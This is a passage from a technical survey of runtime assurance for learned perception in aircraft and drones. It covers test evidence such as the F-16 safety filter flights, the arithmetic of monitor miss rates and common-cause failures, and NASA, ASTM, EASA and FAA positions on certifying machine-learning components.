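To test their system, the researchers took 70 images from video sequences not used in training and degraded them to imitate camera faults, bad weather and problems with the drone's motion. They gave the chosen site the highest hazard score if the true labels showed any road, car or building in it. They compared their system with a drone that switches off its motors and opens its parachute on the spot, and report that their system appears much safer.

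The comparison with the parachute measures the value of the whole system, and most of that value may come from choosing a site at all. The monitor's contribution is the difference between the sites chosen with and without it. The researchers found no errors when they gave the site-selection steps perfect labels from the training images, which suggests that the network's labelling is the part that needs monitoring.

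This evaluation measures the consequences of decisions, which a detection score does not. However, the drone does not fly to the site in the test, so the result would not reflect a bus moving into the landing area during the descent or a gust carrying the parachute onto a road.

### Evidence from flight

The taxiing and landing results above date from 2022 to 2024 and all come from simulators, mathematical models or stored images. The more recent taxiing studies *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) and *GUARDIAN* (2026) also used simulation. Runtime assurance has been tested in flight, but as protection against other kinds of failure.

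#### The F-16 safety filter

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes flights of a safety filter on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 fighter modified to test autonomous control. A safety filter changes commands as little as necessary to keep the aircraft within its limits. Over five flights in September 2024, a human pilot at Edwards Air Force Base in California tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force.

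The filter mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, a level turn of 180 degrees:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ = exp(−β*h*)

The margin *h* is the closest the aircraft would come to any limit if it began the backup turn now, and β sets how early the filter intervenes. With β = 1, the backup has 5% of the control at a margin of 3, half at 0.7 and all at zero. The pilot therefore loses control gradually and regains it when turning away from the limit.

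The system completed all 14 test points. In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed between the two. The g-force briefly exceeded its 4 g limit by a fraction of a g, because the filter limited the command and the aircraft's response overshot that command. Near the altitude floor, the aircraft moved up and down slightly as the pilot and the backup gave opposing commands.

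The pilot's recorded commands are a partial baseline, because they show what the aircraft was told to do but not how often violations would have occurred without the filter. If the 14 test points were comparable independent trials, 14 successes would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 19%.

These flights used neither learned perception nor a confidence estimate. The untrusted component was the pilot, and the filter received the aircraft's state from its ordinary sensors. The backup's share of control depends on *h*, so if a camera-based estimate gave a margin of 3 when the true margin was zero, the backup would have 5% of the control when it should have all of it. A designer could reduce *h* when perception is uncertain, but Singletary and colleagues did not test this.

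#### Other flights

In 2022, Collins and Boeing flight-tested a learned collision-avoidance network with runtime assurance, using the kind of design that Cofer describes. The network planned routes and did not interpret camera images, and the monitor's choice of route did not depend on confidence in perception.

NASA's drone flights come closer in that the risk manager acted on an estimated probability, but the flights used no learned perception and did not measure a safety gain.

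*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) applies confidence methods to flight testing itself. It combines a prediction model, a comparison with the most similar recorded cases and conformal prediction, and presents this as a case study in learning safety from data.

### How the studies compare

| Study | Learned perception in the loop | Confidence figure driving the decision | Real flight | Measured safety gain |
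|---|---|---|---|---|
| Păsăreanu and colleagues, taxiing | Represented by its error rates | No, fixed rules on activations | No | Yes, lower calculated probability of leaving the taxiway |
| Sinha and colleagues, taxiing | Yes | Yes, calibrated anomaly score | No | Yes, no departures, and over 80% of stopped runs would have failed |
| Chakraborty and colleagues, taxiing | Yes | Yes, calibrated failure score | No | Yes, 42% fewer failing states |
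| Guérin and colleagues, drone landing | Yes, on stored images | Yes, in two of the three monitors | No | Yes, compared with an immediate parachute |
| Collins and Boeing, collision avoidance | No, learned route planning | No, predicted flight paths | Yes | No comparative figure established |
| NASA, drone risk manager | No | Yes, estimated risk | Yes | No |
| Singletary and colleagues, F-16 | No | No | Yes | All 14 test points completed, without an unprotected baseline |

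None of these studies tests learned perception in real flight with decisions based on its confidence estimates, so none measures whether that combination makes flight safer. Unpublished company tests may have done so. In Boeing's 2025 taxi tests, a real aircraft carried a machine-learning system with pilots on board to take over, which removes one practical obstacle to such a study.

The least risky first test would be to have a pilot taxi the aircraft while the monitor only records what it would have done, as NASA's risk manager did in its first 61 flights. Such a trial can measure how often the aircraft would have stopped unnecessarily. It would provide little evidence of how many runway departures the monitor would prevent, because the pilot steers back long before the aircraft nears the edge. To measure that, engineers would have to provoke perception errors and let the aircraft respond,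 for example on a wide paved area with a painted centreline and a virtual runway edge.

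## Making the case for approval

An applicant for approval has to turn test results into an argument that a regulator can check. Engineers call this an assurance case: a set of claims about safety, the evidence for each claim, and the reasoning that connects them. For a perception network with a monitor, the case has to support these claims:

- The monitor detects dangerous perception errors reliably, and early enough for the aircraft to act.
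- The decision logic chooses a suitable response to every combination of alarms.
- The fallback is safe from every state in which the logic may call on it.
- Together they reduce the risk from the network by a stated amount, after allowing for any harm they cause themselves.

Engineers can prove properties of the decision logic, as the Collins team did, and can analyse brakes with established methods. The monitor is usually the hardest part, because its reliability depends on how the network fails.

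### How much risk a monitor removes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that perception is dangerously wrong once in 10,000 landings and that the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of these errors. Multiplying the two rates gives one undetected error in 10 million landings.

The multiplication is valid only if 1 in 1,000 is the miss rate in the very cases where the network fails. A dirty lens or a low sun can mislead the network and blind a camera-based monitor at the same time, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Let *p* be the network's failure rate, *m* the monitor's ordinary miss rate and *c* the share of network failures that also blind the monitor. The rate of undetected errors is then

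*p* × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*]

If *c* is 1%, the result is about 1 in 910,000, or 11 times the simple product. The fallback can also fail, and false alarms can cause accidents. The table adds these effects one at a time.

| Assumption added | Dangerous outcomes |
|---|---|
| Network alone | 1 in 10,000 landings |
| Monitor misses 1 in 1,000 errors, with no common causes | 1 in 10 million |
| 1% of network failures also blind the monitor | 1 in 910,000 |
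| The fallback fails 1 time in 1,000 | 1 in 835,000 |
| 1% of landings have a false alarm, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident | 1 in 770,000 |

A monitor that catches 99.9% of ordinary errors therefore reduces the total risk by a factor of 77, not 1,000.

Applicants can also use the formula to decide what to improve. With 1% common-cause failures, making the monitor ten times better lowers the rate of undetected errors only from 1 in 910,000 to 1 in 990,000. Cutting the common-cause share to 0.1% instead lowers it to 1 in 5 million. An applicant in this position would therefore gain more from a monitor that uses a different sensor than from a better monitor on the same camera.

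Aviation's strictest target, one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, is much harder to reach. To meet it on a one-hour flight with one landing, the monitor could miss no more than 1 in 100,000 of this network's dangerous errors, including any it misses because the same cause made both the network and the monitor fail.

### How many failures a test needs

To show at 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 independent failure cases in which the monitor misses none:

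0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If the true miss rate were 1 in 1,000, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no misses in 3,000 cases. If one miss occurs, about 4,700 cases are needed for the same level of confidence.

The test cases have to be ones where the network fails, which a good network seldom does. If it makes one dangerous error in 10,000 landings, collecting 3,000 natural failures would take about 30 million landings. Engineers therefore have to provoke failures in a simulator or on a test track, and these have to resemble natural failures. The failures also have to be independent, because 3,000 frames of the same shadow amount to little more than one case.

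A representative test would also expose common-cause failures. If 1% of real failures blind the monitor, it would miss about 30 of 3,000 representative cases. But a simulator that models only a clean lens produces no dirty-lens failures, however many cases the engineers run. A perfect score in that simulator supports the claimed miss rate only for the kinds of failure the engineers thought to include.

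The network's own failure rate also needs evidence. Showing that dangerous errors occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 landings takes about 30,000 representative landings with no dangerous errors.

### What NASA and ASTM ask of monitors and fallbacks

*Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023) compiles preliminary NASA recommendations to inform regulators and standards bodies. Brat and Pai checked the recommendations against F3269-21, the ASTM standard that describes the runtime assurance pattern, and the two agree on many points.

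| Subject | NASA recommendation | ASTM requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Rigour of development | Match it to the worst outcome the monitor is meant to prevent | Set it from the system safety analysis |
| Inputs | The monitor confirms that its inputs are valid and trusted | The input manager supplies the monitor with assured data |
| Readiness of the fallback | Match it to the importance of the safety function | The fallback's output is available when the switch selects it |
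| Conflicting commands | The fallback does not conflict with the primary function | Exactly one source provides the output at any time |
| Switching | Responses are stable | The design deals with jolts, timing, delay and stability |

NASA's recommendations on independence bear most directly on learned perception. The conditions that make the network fail must not disable the monitor or the fallback, and the monitor should be as independent of the network as possible. A standard deviation that the network predicts for its own output meets these recommendations poorly. The Gaussian-process model of the taxiing network meets them somewhat better, but it still relies on the network's features. A satellite position meets them unless the system uses the camera to reset it, as the Collins design did.

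Brat and Pai also want engineers to verify that the fallback is safe from any state in which the monitor may trigger it. In the earlier taxiing example, braking alone would fail this test with a heading error of 15 degrees, so the applicant would have to add steering to the fallback or restrict the speed.

They accept that a monitor for a more critical function may raise more false warnings. But applicants must also identify the hazards the monitor itself introduces and include them in the safety analysis, so the case for approval should cover the last row of the risk table.

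Brat and Pai recommend writing safety properties in a formal logic where possible, and they allow that logic to be probabilistic. An applicant could therefore include confidence estimates in a safety property, for example by requiring the aircraft to stop unless the probability that it is within 2 m of the centreline is at least 99%. The applicant would still have to show that the probability is calibrated.

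### How much credit a monitor can earn

NASA and ASTM disagree about whether a monitored function must itself be assured. ASTM advocates runtime assurance for functions that have not gone through the usual development assurance. Brat and Pai, however, hold that a monitor never removes the obligation to assure the function it protects.

The disagreement affects how much testing the monitor needs. Suppose the target is one undetected error in 10 million landings. If the applicant can show that the network fails only once in 10,000 landings, the monitor can miss 1 in 1,000 of those failures. If nobody has assured the network, a cautious regulator may assume that it could fail on any landing. The monitor alone would then have to achieve a miss rate of 1 in 10 million, and testing it would take about 30 million failure cases instead of 3,000.

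Supporters of ASTM's approach can answer that engineers need not rely on statistics if the monitor is simple enough to verify. The F-16's ground-collision system, for example, protects against pilot error even though no software standard covers the pilot's decisions, and it does not need to know why the pilot erred. Brat and Pai themselves list it among aviation's successful uses of runtime assurance. Relying on verified parts also lets developers improve the network without rebuilding the whole safety argument. If regulators insisted on conventional evidence for every network, they would exclude many learned functions, because developers cannot produce that evidence.

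Brat and Pai reply that the applicant must show that the complete system is safe. Components can interact in unforeseen and hazardous ways, and assurance of the network adds another layer of protection. The network's failure rate also determines how often the aircraft depends on the rest of the system. If the network failed in one landing out of ten, the same monitor would let through one error in 10,000 landings, and the aircraft would have to go around on about one approach in ten.

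ASTM's standard warns that designers "should not use RTA [runtime assurance] as a substitute for poor complex function design". Brat and Pai think this supports their view, because a regulator needs assurance objectives to judge whether a design is poor. They add that learned functions raise assurance problems that runtime assurance has not solved, citing the paper by Fenn and colleagues. Pai is an author of both works, so they are not independent judgements.

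ASTM's position is most convincing where the monitor can measure the safety property directly with trusted sensors. For taxiing, a satellite position and a brake command may come close to that. In a camera-only landing, however, the monitor has to infer the error from the same images the network misread, and nobody can verify that inference line by line. In that case, the monitor should be given only as much credit toward approval as tests on real failures justify, and the network needs its own evidence.

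### What EASA accepts

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which is guidance, not regulation. The paper replaces some of the usual software evidence with "learning assurance", which covers the data, the training process and tests of whether the model works on new inputs and under disturbances. The paper also includes separate measures for the risk that remains when nobody can fully explain the model.

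EASA does not accept supervised learning in components that need assurance level A or B, the levels for functions whose failure would be catastrophic or hazardous. It accepts unsupervised learning, which trains on unlabelled data, only up to level D. EASA intends to revisit these restrictions as experience grows.

EASA also rules out lowering the assurance level of any item within a "machine-learning constituent", its term for a model together with its pre- and post-processing. Designers can normally lower an item's level when an independent item backs it up. EASA's wording leaves some doubt about whether the ban applies when the backup is a monitor outside the constituent. If it does, a network in a level A function has to remain at level A, where EASA does not accept it. If the ban covers only backup from items inside the constituent, a level C network with a level A monitor could qualify.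 An applicant would need to settle this with EASA before choosing an architecture.

#### Operating limits

EASA wants applicants to define an operational domain for the whole system and an operational design domain for the learned constituent. The design domain sets out the conditions in which the model has to work, such as the range of light, weather and runway types. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), EASA's guidelines require applicants to demonstrate complete coverage of that domain, with no critical gaps.

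Complete coverage is hard to achieve because the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten conditions with five ranges each, for example, produce nearly 9.8 million combinations. Testing time of day and cloud cover separately might miss a combination like the one behind TaxiNet's afternoon shadow errors. A narrower domain is easier to cover, but the aircraft then needs a way to detect when it has left that domain.

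#### Monitoring and confidence

In its concept paper, EASA also asks for data recording, to monitor safety continuously and to help investigators after an accident. The paper's provisions on voice interfaces include something close to a confidence-driven fallback. The system should monitor how well it is interpreting speech and, when its precision is no longer sufficient, announce that it is suspending speech and indicate which other means of communication to use. A camera network that stops providing estimates needs a similar replacement.

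EASA (2026) suggested questions that aviation authorities in the Asia-Pacific region could ask applicants. They include how the operator will detect declining performance and changes in the data after deployment, and whether the human's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions. EASA added that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself. An applicant who relies on handing over to a pilot would therefore need evidence that pilots can manage the handover.

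#### Aircraft without a pilot on board

Issue 02 covers EASA's Level 1 systems, which assist a person, and Level 2 systems, which act automatically while a person oversees them and can override them. A taxiing system that brakes by itself under a pilot's supervision would be Level 2. Level 3 systems have full authority, and either a person monitors them remotely or nobody is involved.

In June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 03 that extends the guidance to Level 3, and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The proposal also addresses reinforcement learning, which Lazarus and colleagues used to learn when a drone should open its parachute.

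The binding rules are at an earlier stage. On 10 November 2025, EASA responded to the European Union's AI Act by publishing NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness. EASA expects them to maintain the current level of safety. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal prepares for Levels 1 and 2. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA's September 2026 summary of its recent work lists only the first proposal. Developers of pilotless aircraft therefore have proposed guidance to follow but no settled European route to approval.

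### The FAA's position and the joint industry standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in August 2024. It plans future work and does not give applicants a miss rate or calibration level to meet. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) cites the roadmap for the principle of using existing standards wherever they fit, and for the view that a learned component's detailed requirements correspond to whatever the network learned from its data.

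As of 2026, two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, are still writing ED-324/ARP6983, a standard for developing and certifying aviation products that use machine learning. Until they publish it, applicants have to agree with the regulator on what evidence is sufficient for each project.

### A trial argument for a runway alignment system

The FAA published the study by Paul and colleagues, who work at GE companies, in July 2026. It does not represent FAA policy. They tried out an approach called Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative for software that existing standards do not suit. A product has to possess three properties:

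- **Intent:** its requirements correctly and completely express what people want it to do.
- **Correctness:** it meets those requirements in foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything in it that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable effect.

Their hypothetical system steers an aircraft along the runway centreline after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a neural network that estimates cross-track error and heading error. An input filter in front of each network rejects images unlike the training data. A flight management system compares the three results and sends commands to the autopilot. The researchers assumed that the system needed assurance level A, which EASA does not currently accept for learned components.

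Innocuity is the hardest property to argue for, because engineers cannot trace parts of a network to requirements. The researchers therefore require the applicant to identify every way the component could contribute to a hazard, and to address each with a requirement on the component or on the equipment that receives its output. They include wrong answers on ordinary images among these hazard contributions, even though some wrong answers are normal for a network. They acknowledge that proving the list complete is hard.

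#### What three cameras protect against

The network cannot detect its own error on an ordinary image, so the researchers rely on redundancy. The flight management system must announce a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. At ten cycles a second, an aircraft rolling at 60 m/s would cover 60 m before the announcement.

The comparison works only if the networks fail separately, because networks that output the same wrong position would not trigger the announcement. If each network is dangerously wrong once in 10,000 landings, and their failures are independent, at least two would fail together in about 3 of every 100 million landings. If 1% of failures affect all three at once, the rate rises to about one in a million.

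The study's data give reason to expect such agreement. The researchers used a network trained on about 179,000 simulated images, all from a camera on the right wing. Its average squared error was four to six times as high at night as in the other conditions. Three copies of it would probably all do badly at night, and the two cameras in other positions would need their own training images.

If the filters reject the images from all three cameras, they prevent a wrong estimate but also leave the aircraft without steering. The researchers classify both incorrect steering and loss of steering as catastrophic, so the system would need another source of position or a person ready to steer. In the version without a person on board, nobody can act on an announcement.

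#### What the argument still needs

The study shows an applicant how to organise an argument, and some of its conditions are immediately useful. The team that develops the network and the team that qualifies it must use separate data, so that nobody tunes the network to pass its final test. The aircraft must also process images exactly as the developers did, or the test results may not apply.

Paul and colleagues do not provide the evidence needed to complete the argument. They leave open how to define an abnormal image, measure whether a dataset is representative, quantify a network's failure probability and detect its failures during operation. The risk calculation depends on these quantities, so the argument cannot yet support a stated reduction in risk.

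### Keeping the argument up to date

Approval is based on what engineers knew before the aircraft entered service. From 2020, Asaadi, Denney, Pai and their colleagues developed the dynamic assurance case, which links some of its claims to measurements taken during operation. For the taxiing system, these measurements include the assurance measure.

During a taxi run, the contingency manager slows or stops the aircraft when the assurance measure falls. The approved argument already covers this response, so it does not have to change. Between missions, engineers compare the collected measurements with the argument's claims and revise the argument if the two no longer match.

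Suppose the case includes an estimate that the disengagement mechanism fails once in 1,000 uses, based on one failure in 1,000 tests. If the mechanism fails on its first use in service, the combined record is two failures in 1,001 uses, and the estimate nearly doubles. The failure may have come from a design fault, a maintenance error or bad luck, and each calls for a different response. Engineers might repair the mechanism, restrict operations to daylight or lower a threshold.

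This is a good reason to revise the safety argument between missions rather than during them. One taxi run provides too little data to distinguish these causes, and nobody on board can review a new argument before the aircraft acts on it. A faulty monitor could also produce the measurements used to justify relaxing a limit.

Brat and Pai recommend monitoring the assurance argument in flight where possible, and recording data for later analysis. This is compatible with waiting, because the aircraft can check in flight whether an assumption, such as the approved visibility, still holds and respond with a fallback that the regulator has already accepted.

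Service logs, however, record false alarms as unnecessary stops but may not show a perception error the monitor missed if the aircraft happened to stay on the runway. Counting only recorded alarms would therefore make the monitor look better than it is. To find the misses, operators would have to compare the network's estimates after each mission with an independent position record, such as corrected satellite data, and count the errors that raised no alarm.
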